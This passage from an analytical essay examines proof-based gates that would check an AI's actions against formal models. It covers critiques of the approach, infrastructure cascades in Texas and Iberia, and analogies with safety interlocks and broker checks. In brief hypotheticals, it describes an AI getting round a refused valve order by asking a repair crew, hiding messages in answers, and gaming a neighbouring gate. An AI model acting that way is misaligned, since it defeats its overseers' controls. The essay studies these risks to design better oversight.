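ARIA's early plans fit the argument. Dalrymple wanted the first applications to be "known in principle", meaning that scientists already understood the process and could measure it in enough detail, so the remaining difficulty was that "there's just a lot of moving parts". He also wanted them to be "predictable in principle", so that small errors in the starting measurements wouldn't make the forecast useless. A power grid meets both criteria, while an advertising campaign probably meets neither. Dalrymple named advertising, sales, media and entertainment as fields where reliability isn't the key concern.

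But he wrote these criteria to choose demonstrations that teams could finish within a few years, and his list of areas to explore already included some that fit them poorly, such as weather forecasting, epidemics and long-term research planning. Small errors grow quickly in weather systems, the course of an epidemic depends on how people behave, and a research plan deals with discoveries that nobody has made yet.

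### A bold claim and its critics

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro went further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), claiming that people can precisely model "physical, digital, and social systems" and define guardrails for what may happen in them. Under their proposal, even an AI whose workings nobody understands would have to supply a safety proof with each action it recommended.

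Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its landing software was free of certain internal flaws, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would still leave a 40 per cent chance of failure.

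Dickson also thought supporters of guaranteed safety were promising a failure rate of zero. In a comment on the essay, Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can include a probability of harm, such as Dalrymple's limit of one in ten thousand. That answers the complaint, but someone still has to show that real equipment stays within the limit.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) explains how they might. The model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, it might establish that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Formal methods researchers call this a sound overapproximation, because the model allows for everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. The water tank model treated rain and leaks this way.

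### Missing data and chaos

Dickson thinks people won't be able to collect the data such models need. By 2024, scientists at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain in fine detail, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes.

This is a serious problem for a model that has to predict exactly what a person will do, but a gate often needs only a limit on what they might do. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, and the engineers added three imaginary springs to the simulation, which brought it close enough for the robot to beat most human players. She concedes that nobody has certified how far the springs differ from real rubber, so the robot shows that a crude model can be useful but not that it can support a proof.

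Wider limits also make a gatekeeper block more actions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who took part in the drafting workshop for *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinks the limits would usually be too wide to be useful, and called the opposite claim "risible" in a comment on Ammann's reply. A model that puts a patient's temperature between 0 and 100 degrees is correct, but no treatment could pass a check against it. He asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. ARIA's programme might have supplied one if it had kept its second phase of applications.

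Chaotic systems raise a similar issue, because tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is worthless. But chaos prevents a safety proof only when safety depends on the details that nobody can predict. For example, nobody can predict where a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) will be in a few minutes. It can't gain energy by itself, though, so an engineer can still prove that it will never swing above a certain height.

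On a power grid, the difficulty of modelling mainly limits how far ahead a gatekeeper can approve actions. Suppose the grid needs at least 4 gigawatts of wind power when a certain gas plant is off. For the next hour, forecasters are sure of 5 to 7 gigawatts, so the gatekeeper lets the AI turn the plant off. For an hour ten days from now, they can only be sure of 0 to 10 gigawatts, so the gatekeeper blocks the action. The AI can ask again nearer the time, but that doesn't help with decisions people have to make years ahead, such as where to build a power line. Ammann accepts that her approach suits fields that chaos does not dominate.

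### Three ways to check DNA

Biology is a harder case. Companies sell machines that make DNA to order, and a gate could stop an AI from using one to make a dangerous virus. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus will affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compared the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

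Supporters of gatekeepers replied that a gate wouldn't need to do this, and they described three simpler checks:

- **A list of forbidden sequences.** The machine provably cannot make certain known pathogens. One commenter pointed out that this was closer to the original proposal than Dickson's simulated bodies.
- **A test for infection.** Ammann suggests comparing every protein that a virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. For a virus with 30 proteins and a list of 3,000 surface proteins, that would be 90,000 comparisons, each covering only a tiny patch of cell membrane.
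- **A list of permitted sequences.** Omohundro would have a biosafety board approve sequences in advance, and the machine would make nothing else.

The infection test is ingenious, but it would miss some harmful DNA. Dickson notes that DNA can do harm without being able to enter a cell by itself, if someone inserts it directly into human cells with a gene-editing tool. Ammann acknowledges that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The list of permitted sequences is much easier to enforce, because the board would make the biological judgements and the machine would only have to compare sequences.

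A machine with the forbidden list would make a new sequence that nobody understands, whereas a machine with the permitted list would not make it until the board had considered it. Neither machine has any information about what the sequence does.

### People in crowds and people alone

Human behaviour is easier to model for large groups than for individuals. Suppose a million households each have a 10 per cent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, independently of one another. The expected number boiling one is 100,000, with a standard deviation of 300. A grid operator can therefore be almost certain that the actual number will fall between 98,500 and 101,500, even without being able to predict what any one household will do.

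The calculation fails if the households stop acting independently. At half-time in a big football match, many of them boil kettles at once. Engineers can plan for a match, but an AI that messages a million customers could cause a surge of its own. A statistical model of people's behaviour therefore works only while the AI has no way to persuade them.

Persuasion itself seems too hard to model formally. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead people, since the user might post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and the modeller wouldn't know whose mind to model. What counts as misleading is also hard to define, because a genuine photograph can deceive people when shown out of context. Ammann largely agrees, and doesn't think her approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

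She does suggest a way to limit what an AI could hide in a technical answer. The AI would have to prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists. It could then choose only whether to give that solution, which amounts to one bit of information, too little for a hidden message.

In the discussion of Ammann's reply, a sceptic asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. Another reader proposed assuming that manipulating a person takes some minimum number of bits, and keeping the AI's answers below it. Nobody knows what that minimum is. If it were 1,000 bits, an ordinary chatbot would reach it in 125 characters of plain text, which is shorter than many text messages.

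### How far verification reaches now

For a long time, verifying software took a great deal of work. The seL4 microkernel has about 8,700 lines of code, and its first full proof, completed in 2009, took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. In the helicopter tests of DARPA's HACMS programme, attackers who already controlled one part of the computer couldn't break into the parts that flew the machine. But the proofs covered only the software and didn't show that the helicopter would stay in the air, just as the proof about Perseverance didn't show that it would land.

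AI is making proofs much easier to produce. The best success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in formal mathematics, rose from 26 to 63 per cent in about a year, according to Ammann's reply of early 2025. By November 2025, researchers had described olympiad-level formal proofs in *Nature*.

In the 2026 edition of the programme's thesis, Ammann argues that verification hasn't kept up with the amount of code AI can produce. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists without help. The testers estimated that the job would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The program is nearly twice as long as seL4, but nobody proved it correct.

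Neural networks that control machines are harder still. Ammann warns that it may not be tractable to prove exactly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She hopes that learned certificates, like those for the nine simulated rooms, will work instead, but a national grid is a far larger problem than nine rooms.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with the earlier work of modelling and measuring. He argued that advanced AI would be like adding more human experts to problems on which experts have already spent millions of hours. That probably underestimates how much AI could speed up the modelling, since it can read papers and draft equations far more quickly than people can. His argument is more convincing about measurement, because someone still has to put sensors in the pipes, and reasoning alone won't reveal how an untested valve behaves after ten years.

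Ammann has nonetheless widened the list of things to model. Besides software, chips, grids and water systems, it now includes hospital triage, construction schedules, ecology and the national economy. She expects fields such as economics to need a weaker standard, with software checking models for "consistency" rather than correctness. That standard could be useful for advising people but would be a poor basis for a gate. Two economic models could both be consistent with the evidence yet disagree about whether an interest rate rise would cause a recession. A gate might then approve or refuse the same action depending on which model it used.

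Election campaigns and advertising still aren't on the list, so the basic argument holds for them. Formal models cover more than they did in 2024, but still far from everything an AI might do.

### Let it pass, refuse it or ask someone

Whether these gaps keep a gatekeeper's remit small depends on the rule for actions its model doesn't cover. Suppose an AI at a water company proposes 1,000 actions a day. The gatekeeper's model covers 900 of them, all orders to pumps and valves. The other 100 include emails to customers, instructions to repair crews, purchases and a letter urging local councillors to approve higher prices.

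If the company lets unmodelled actions pass, the gate has authority only over pumps and valves, and the AI can write to the councillors unchecked. The argument for a small remit assumes this rule, which has an obvious loophole. After the gate refuses an order to open a valve, the AI can ask a repair crew to open it by hand. To prevent this, the company would have to check the AI's messages as well, or extend the gate's authority to people by requiring the crew to get its approval.

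If the company chooses default refusal, the AI can't send the letter or any of the emails. This keeps the AI out of local politics, even though the gate contains no model of politics. The company's staff can still write the letter themselves. But if a government imposed the same rule on all powerful AI, those systems couldn't do most teaching, journalism, campaigning or open-ended research. The rule blocks whatever people can't model well enough to verify, so it would forbid more if people were worse at modelling.

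If the company refers unmodelled actions to people, the limit determines how much work they have. Reviewing 100 actions a day at six minutes each takes ten hours, which is more than one person's job. If the AI becomes ten times busier, the company needs 13 reviewers working eight-hour days. If it employs only two, they have just under a minute for each decision. They might then approve nearly everything, which is close to letting all unmodelled actions through, or reject whatever they have no time to understand, which is close to refusing them by default.

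A better model also has a different effect under each rule. Suppose engineers learn to model 40 of the 100 actions:

| Rule for unmodelled actions | Before the better model | After the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Let them pass | All 100 go ahead unchecked | The gate can block any of the 40 |
| Refuse them | The AI can do none of them | The gate can approve any of the 40 |
| Refer them to people | Ten hours of review a day | Six hours of review a day |

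When unmodelled actions pass, progress in modelling gives the gate more power. Under default refusal, the same progress gives the AI more freedom.

Most designs for proof-based gates, including Dalrymple's action gate and Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, refuse any action that isn't verified as safe. Part of Ammann's plan for preventing pandemics would deny people any DNA fragment that could help a virus enter cells unless someone could make an antibody against it. These designers chose default refusal for safety, because a dangerous AI would look for whatever the gate let through. The rule also lets a gate block actions that are too difficult to model.

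The limit on authority has to come from deciding which AI systems must go through the gate. Ammann would leave chatbots to other safety methods, which keeps the gate's remit small but leaves out some of the AI systems that worry people most. The sceptic who asked about psychology also asked whether Ammann was proposing that nobody build such systems, or that people use them only for tasks they can formally verify. If the latter, the sceptic asked, what share of economically valuable work would remain? The replies gave no estimate. If a universal rule refused actions by default, powerful AI could legally do only that share of the work.

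Gates that estimate risk would avoid much of this problem because they don't need a formal model of each action. Proof-based gates could also become widespread even if each one covered little. Ammann expects to reach many parts of the economy by using the same tools to build many narrow gates, each with its own model. The difficulty of writing those models would not affect whether thousands of plant operators or one regulator controlled the gates.

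## Must a gatekeeper for one network also model its neighbours?

Using many narrow gates, each with its own model, could limit the authority of each one. But a gate for one network can make the wrong decision because of events in another. For example, gas-fired power stations depend on pipelines, and some of the compressors that push gas through those pipelines run on electricity. A gate that models only the power grid could approve an order that cuts power to those compressors and leaves power stations short of gas an hour later.

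Dalrymple expected this problem and wanted models from different fields to fit together. His examples included the lockdown that changes the demand for power and vaccine research that changes the course of an epidemic. Together, they suggest that a gate for a power grid might have to model vaccine research.

### Four kinds of dependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds:

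| Kind | What links the systems | Example for a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | One uses what the other produces | Power stations burn gas |
| Cyber | One needs information that the other carries | Control signals travel over a phone network |
| Geographic | Both are in the same place | A flood hits a substation and a water pumping station |
| Logical | Rules, markets or human decisions | A lockdown changes when people use power |

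Logical links are the easiest to overlook. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) observed that most analyses focus on physical and cyber links, and to a lesser extent on geographic ones. Engineers who build a gate might do the same, because their drawings show pipes but not the clauses of gas contracts.

### Why separate checks can fail

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) shows mathematically how much a link between networks can matter. It models two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. A station or computer also stops working if it loses its connection to the main part of its own network.

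If some stations fail, their computers fail with them, which cuts other computers off from the main network. The stations that need those computers then fail too, and this repeats until nothing else fails.

If the links within each network are random, both networks collapse unless their nodes have at least about 2.45 links on average, whereas a single network needs an average of only one. With an average of four links, a single network keeps a large connected core until about 75 per cent of its nodes fail, but coupled networks lose theirs after about 39 per cent fail. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing, while coupled networks collapse abruptly. In the four-link example, about 31 per cent of the nodes still work just before the collapse, and almost none do just after.

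Suppose a storm destroys half the stations. A gate that modelled only the power network would calculate that about 80 per cent of the remaining stations were still connected to each other. In the coupled model, no large group of stations survives.

Networks with a few highly connected hubs usually withstand random failures well, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs make coupled networks more fragile. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and concentrating links at hubs leaves fewer for other nodes.

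Real networks don't follow these rules exactly. Control rooms have batteries, and engineers don't connect power stations to computers at random. So the thresholds are no use to a working gate, but the model shows that two networks can each pass a separate check and still fail together.

### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power stations across Texas and neighbouring states. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 people died, according to the official inquiry by FERC, the American federal energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees the reliability of the grid (*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, 2021).

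The gas and electricity networks failed together. Frozen wells and processing plants cut the gas supply, and gas supply problems accounted for 27.3 per cent of the outages and output reductions at power stations. The Texas grid operator had to disconnect customers to prevent a total collapse. At one point it had nine minutes to stop another 17,000 megawatts of generation from shutting down.

Some of the sites that lost power produced or processed gas, and loss of power caused 23.5 per cent of the fall in gas production. Many of these sites weren't on the lists of critical customers to keep connected.

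A gate that modelled only electricity would have approved an order to disconnect the gas sites, because the grid urgently needed to reduce demand. It would not have accounted for the effect on the power stations' fuel supply. Even a gate with a good model of the gas network would have needed data on which circuits supplied those sites.

A gate could also have made a mistake months earlier, when planners estimated how much generation would be available that winter. They counted gas-fired stations at full capacity, even those without a firm contract, which entitles a customer to gas when supplies are short. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid to the north of Texas, expected 29,965 MW from gas, but at the worst point fuel problems made more than half of that unavailable.

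But the loop between gas and power was only part of the disaster. FERC and NERC couldn't determine how many gas sites lost power because of deliberate disconnections and how many because of storm damage. Sixty per cent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems already had them before the first deliberate disconnection. Freezing equipment at the power stations caused more outages than fuel problems did. A gate that modelled both networks perfectly in normal weather would still have been wrong about how they behaved in the storm.

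### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The failure spread between companies that shared one electrical system, so even a gatekeeper with a complete model of its own company's equipment could have missed it.

The cause was high voltage. Voltage tends to rise on long power lines that carry little power. Generators can lower it by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth through the network without delivering energy. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power only in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage.

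The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reconstructs the sequence of events. Earlier that day, the Spanish and French operators had used an agreed procedure to calm oscillations on the grid. It worked, but it also reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range.

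At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation in Granada disconnected. Two larger disconnections followed, bringing Spain's losses to 2,010 MW within 20 seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. At 12:33:21, the last ordinary lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

A gate for the Spanish transmission operator would probably have approved the procedure for damping oscillations, since the voltage stayed within limits. It would not have detected how close those limits were to the voltage at which generators disconnected. Many generators also had protection settings that differed from the rules or didn't suit the grid, so a model based on the rules would have been wrong. One manufacturer reported that small solar units, such as those on houses, had disconnected too.

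A gate that modelled only Portugal would have had even less information, because no generator there disconnected until 12:33:18. Portugal's upper voltage limit was 420 kilovolts, while Spain allowed up to 435, so if the gate had applied Portugal's limit to Spain, its model would have been wrong.

The automatic backup didn't help either. It disconnected customers, which helps when a grid has too little generation but couldn't stop a collapse that began with high voltage. A gate that relied on this backup would have needed a proof that covered high voltage as well as generation shortages.

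A better model would have needed data from many companies. *Six months after the Iberian blackout, new expert panel report*, in Modern Power Systems, reported that investigators had found it hard to get good data from several local network operators and generating companies, and were still waiting for information from Spanish companies. A gatekeeper would need such information before an accident.

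### Contracts between gates

A single model of every connected system would be very hard to build and check. **Assume-guarantee reasoning**, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1985, lets engineers check each system separately instead. Each system has a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. Dalrymple's certificates already had a similar form. They would show that if a condition holds for part of a system at one time, the probability of some later result lies within a stated range.

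Suppose a small grid has to supply 520 MW, including 40 MW for the compressors of a gas network. Wind turbines provide 20 MW, and gas-fired stations provide the other 500 MW by burning 100 units of gas an hour. The gas network's gate has proved that if the compressors get at least 40 MW this hour, the stations will get at least 100 units of gas next hour. If the compressors get less power, gas deliveries fall in proportion.

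The wind drops, and the AI that runs the grid has to cut demand by 20 MW, so it proposes halving the power to the compressors. Supply and demand would then balance at 500 MW, so a gatekeeper that models only the grid approves the proposal. An hour later, the gas-fired stations receive 50 units of gas and generate 250 MW, which leaves the grid 250 MW short.

A gate given the contract would block the action, because the compressors would get only 20 MW. It would approve cutting 20 MW from office buildings instead. It doesn't need a model of the pipes and valves, because the contract contains everything about the gas network that matters for this decision.

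A contract can also stop the chain that led to vaccine research. If health and energy planners can guarantee that demand will stay between 400 and 560 MW with or without a lockdown, the grid's gatekeeper can check its plans against that range without modelling the epidemic.

Such contracts can fail because the guarantees in them are false. The Texas inquiry found that 81 per cent of the outages that freezing caused at power stations happened at temperatures above the minimum the units were supposedly designed to withstand. A gate that relied on those design temperatures would have overestimated how much cold the units could take.

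Many pipeline companies said they had met all their firm commitments during the gas shortage, but only 29 per cent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport. Planners had assumed deliveries that nobody had guaranteed. Software that compares each assumption with the matching guarantee could have caught this mistake, though not the false design temperatures.

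### When the assumptions go in a circle

In the small example, the gas network needs power and the power stations need gas. Suppose the two gates prove these statements:

- If the compressors have enough power, the stations have enough gas.
- If the stations have enough gas, the compressors have enough power.

If both statements refer to the same moment, they don't show that both networks are safe. They are also true when there is no gas and no power, so neither proof rules out a complete blackout.

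A time delay can fix this. Suppose enough power this hour guarantees enough gas next hour, and enough gas this hour guarantees enough power next hour. If engineers check that both networks have enough at the start, both will have enough in every later hour, because each hour's supply guarantees the next.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, build this delay into their mathematics. In the simplest version, a system's output depends only on its present state, and its input affects only the next state. They require two things of each system:

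safe(state) and assumption(input) ⇒ safe(next state)

safe(state) ⇒ guarantee(output)

They then check that the guarantees of all the systems, together with any assumptions about the outside world, imply what each system assumes. If this holds and every system starts in a safe state, the whole arrangement stays safe, and nobody has to analyse it as a single system.

The proof applies only if the real networks have the delay it assumes. Gas pipelines often do, because gas stored in the pipes can keep power stations running for a while after production falls. In Spain, the second and third large groups of generators disconnected only a second apart, so hourly contracts between the companies would have been useless. The companies would have needed contracts for much shorter steps or a shared model of fast voltage changes.

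### Problems that grow between networks

Pressure and voltage change continuously, and a network can absorb small disturbances without failing. For such systems, Capucci and Myers use Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its desired state. It is zero in that state and positive everywhere else, and it falls over time if nothing disturbs the system. A disturbance may raise it, but only by a limited amount.

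When engineers connect two systems, each can disturb the other. Capucci and Myers prove that the systems' Lyapunov functions can be combined if there is "enough slack", meaning that each system recovers strongly enough to absorb the disturbances it receives.

For a simple illustration, let *G* measure the trouble in the gas network and *P* the trouble in the power network. Each would recover by itself, but half of the trouble in one feeds into the other:

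d*G*/d*t* ≤ −*G* + 0.5*P*

d*P*/d*t* ≤ −*P* + 0.5*G*

Adding the two lines gives

d(*G* + *P*)/d*t* ≤ −0.5(*G* + *P*)

The total still falls, though only half as fast as it would if the networks were separate. If the 0.5 in the first two lines were 1.2, the last line would allow the total to grow by 0.2(*G* + *P*). Two networks that each recover by themselves could then drive each other further from safety, and separate gates that ignored the connection would approve both.

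Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funded, describe their paper as abstract algebra and leave practical tools for later. In their worked example, one system feeds another in one direction, which is easier to handle than gas and power networks that feed each other. They think the theory could be extended to supermartingale certificates like the toy transformer's.

### From knowing about a neighbour to controlling it

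A gate can model a neighbour without having authority over it. In the small example, the grid's modelled area includes the compressors and the gas network's guarantee, but its remit covers only orders from the grid's own AI, so the grid's gate can't stop the gas company from closing a valve.

The difference becomes harder to maintain when the neighbour can't promise much. Suppose the gas company can guarantee only 60 units an hour in cold weather. That is enough for the stations to generate 300 MW, so the gate has to refuse any plan that needs more from them. The operator could make up the missing 200 MW with reserve generators or by storing fuel at the power stations. Either would cost money but wouldn't give the gate authority over the gas company.

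Now suppose the gas company's own AI sells gas to whoever pays most, and the company can't guarantee any deliveries. The grid would need 500 MW of reserves, enough to replace all its gas-fired generation. It might be cheaper to let the grid's gate block gas sales that would leave the power stations short. A gate's remit tends to expand to include the area it models when no useful assumption limits what the neighbour might do and protecting against the worst case costs too much.

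Past records won't always provide a reliable limit either. If the gas company's AI learns how the grid's gatekeeper makes decisions, it might change its behaviour to get a better price. A forecast based on its earlier behaviour could then fail, so the two companies would need a binding agreement.

Similarly, after a 2011 winter storm in the United States, federal investigators recommended that power stations prepare better for cold weather. In the two regions where freezing caused most outages in 2021, over 40 per cent of the generating companies said they hadn't adopted specific recommendations from the 2011 report or from NERC's guidance. FERC and NERC then proposed making several measures mandatory. One would require generating companies to tell grid operators how much capacity the operators could rely on in the forecast cold, which would give a gate a better assumption. Another would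 require the companies to adapt their power stations to extreme weather, which would control what they do as well as the information they share.

The recommendations after the Iberian blackout also cover how generators behave, including the protection settings of small units in local networks. Keeping a national grid stable could therefore require rules for rooftop solar panels.

Neither inquiry proposed that a grid operator approve every action its neighbours take. Regulators can set common rules and leave companies to decide for themselves within them. They could treat gates the same way, by approving the contracts and letting each gate block only its own company's AI. Whether regulators would stop there also depends on institutional pressures.

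Whoever writes the contracts would still have considerable power. During the Texas storm, homes and power stations competed for the same gas. Suppose a gas network can deliver 130 units, homes need 50 for heating, and a contract guarantees power stations 100. The network's gate would have to block any order that gave homes more than 30.

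## What have safety interlocks and pre-trade checks shown about confined gatekeepers?

For years, chemical plants and stockbrokers have used automatic systems that can block an action, and the authority of most of these systems has stayed narrow. In a plant, an interlock closes a valve or stops a pump when a measurement crosses a limit. At a broker, software checks each order before it goes to the exchange. Neither needs a world model on the scale Dalrymple had in mind.

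### A shutdown system with one job

A plant's main controller continuously adjusts valves, pumps and heaters. *Functional safety*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says designers normally build it to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents. A hazardous plant therefore also has a **safety instrumented system**, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* lists the system's parts as sensors, a logic solver that compares their readings with the limits, and final control elements such as shut-off valves.

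The safety system is one of several defences. In Honeywell's training slides, *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017), the main controller comes first, then an alarm that prompts the operator to act, then the automatic shutdown, and finally a mechanical shutdown. On the water tank, which must never hold more than 90 units, an alarm might sound at 84 and the safety system might cut power to the pump at 86.

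Unlike an action gate, this system responds only to the physical effects of the controller's orders, not to the orders themselves. Engineers therefore have to set the limit low enough to allow for whatever happens while the pump is stopping.

Engineers normally keep the safety system separate from the main controller. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, explains that this reduces common-cause failures, where one fault disables both systems, and systematic failures, which come from mistakes such as design errors. Suppose a stuck level sensor causes half of the occasions when the main controller overfills a tank. If the safety system reads the same sensor, it will miss that half, however reliable its computer is. A second sensor of a different type would catch most of them.

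Manufacturers also sell products that combine the two systems. The Association wrote its guidance because closer integration could undermine the separation between the systems, and it wanted buyers to know what to ask for.

### How rarely it may fail

The international standard IEC 61508 sets requirements for electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 sets them for those in process plants such as refineries. Under both standards, each safety function has a **safety integrity level** (SIL). For a function the plant needs no more than once a year, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed. The middle column below gives the ranges, as listed by Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors. The last column assumes the plant needs the function once every ten years.

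| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Resulting accidents, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | One in 100 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | One in 1,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 10,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 100,000 years |

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the accident rate they can tolerate, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* explains. If the tank would overflow once every five years without the safety system, and its owner will accept one overflow in 10,000 years, the system may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which requires SIL 3.

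The figure holds only if somebody maintains the equipment and nobody bypasses it. A shut-off valve can rust open without anyone noticing until it has to close, so HSE expects periodic tests that reveal hidden faults. Suppose a valve has a 1 per cent chance of developing such a fault each year. With annual tests, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being faulty at a random moment, which is within SIL 2. With a test every four years, that chance rises to about 2 per cent, which is only within SIL 1.

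For functions the plant needs more than once a year, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. An action gate might well be among these functions. If an AI proposed one dangerous order a day, a gate that missed 1 in 10,000 would let one through about every 27 years, even though that miss rate is at the edge of the strictest level for a rarely needed system.

### An attack on the safety system

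In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to take control of the safety controllers at a petrochemical refinery, which MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) places in Saudi Arabia. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) blames the attack on a research institute controlled by the Russian government. The attackers moved from the company's ordinary computers through its industrial network to the safety system, where they changed the controllers' software in memory, which gave them complete remote control.

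American prosecutors charged an employee of the institute. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege in the indictment that the conspirators wanted the safety system to operate unsafely while appearing to work normally.

The plan failed because the malware had bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. The indictment describes two emergency shutdowns. The FBI says the malware was used in June and August, so the company apparently didn't remove the attackers after the first attempt.

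The controllers stopped the plant without having to identify the attack, which is a strong argument for designs that shut down when something unexpected happens. But the plant was also lucky, because malware without those bugs might have left it with no working protection and no sign that anything was wrong. Although the safety system had its own controllers, attackers could reach it from the company's other networks, so it was less independent than it looked.

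### What a broker must check

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that connect directly to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through that connection. The SEC calls these brokers "gatekeepers to the financial markets".

The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls designed to do the following before an order enters the market:

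- reject it if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
- reject it if its price or size suggests a mistake, or if it appears to be a duplicate
- block it if it fails a legal requirement that applies before an order is placed, or if the law bars that person from trading the security
- restrict access to people and accounts that the broker has approved

Suppose a customer has a limit of $50 million, already holds shares worth $40 million and has unfilled orders to buy another $8 million. The broker's software should reject a new order to buy $3 million more, because the total would be $51 million. The software only has to add three numbers and compare the total with the limit. The check doesn't depend on why the customer wants the shares or whether their price will rise.

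The financial checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so customers can't relax their own limits. A broker may assign specific legal checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but remains responsible overall. SEC staff later said that the customer must be better placed than the broker to carry out those checks and must not be trading for its own account, according to the National Law Review. Brokers may also use tools from independent suppliers. The rule requires the checks but lets each broker choose its limits, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

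### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers first had to comply with the rule, it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

Knight's router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg was still on the router's servers, although Knight had stopped using it in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and never tested the function again. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

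From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending orders without recording that they had been filled. Technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

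In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. The trades also affected other people, since the price of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

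Knight's checks for mistaken orders came before the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, which the account would have passed in about a second at that morning's average rate. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. It relied instead on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

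A gatekeeper could have the same gap. If it approves an AI's plan and another program then turns the plan into thousands of commands, a fault in that program can cause harm through commands the gatekeeper hasn't checked. The gatekeeper has to check commands after the last component that can change them.

The case also shows how a local owner can neglect a gate. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

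### A $444 billion mistake

Citigroup had more checks between its traders and the market, and they stopped most of a much larger error. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the one for their value. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

The screen should have shown the basket's value, but a price feed was unavailable and the software used a price of −1. It therefore displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. The figures below come from the *Final Notice* (2024) published by the FCA, which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets.

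| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
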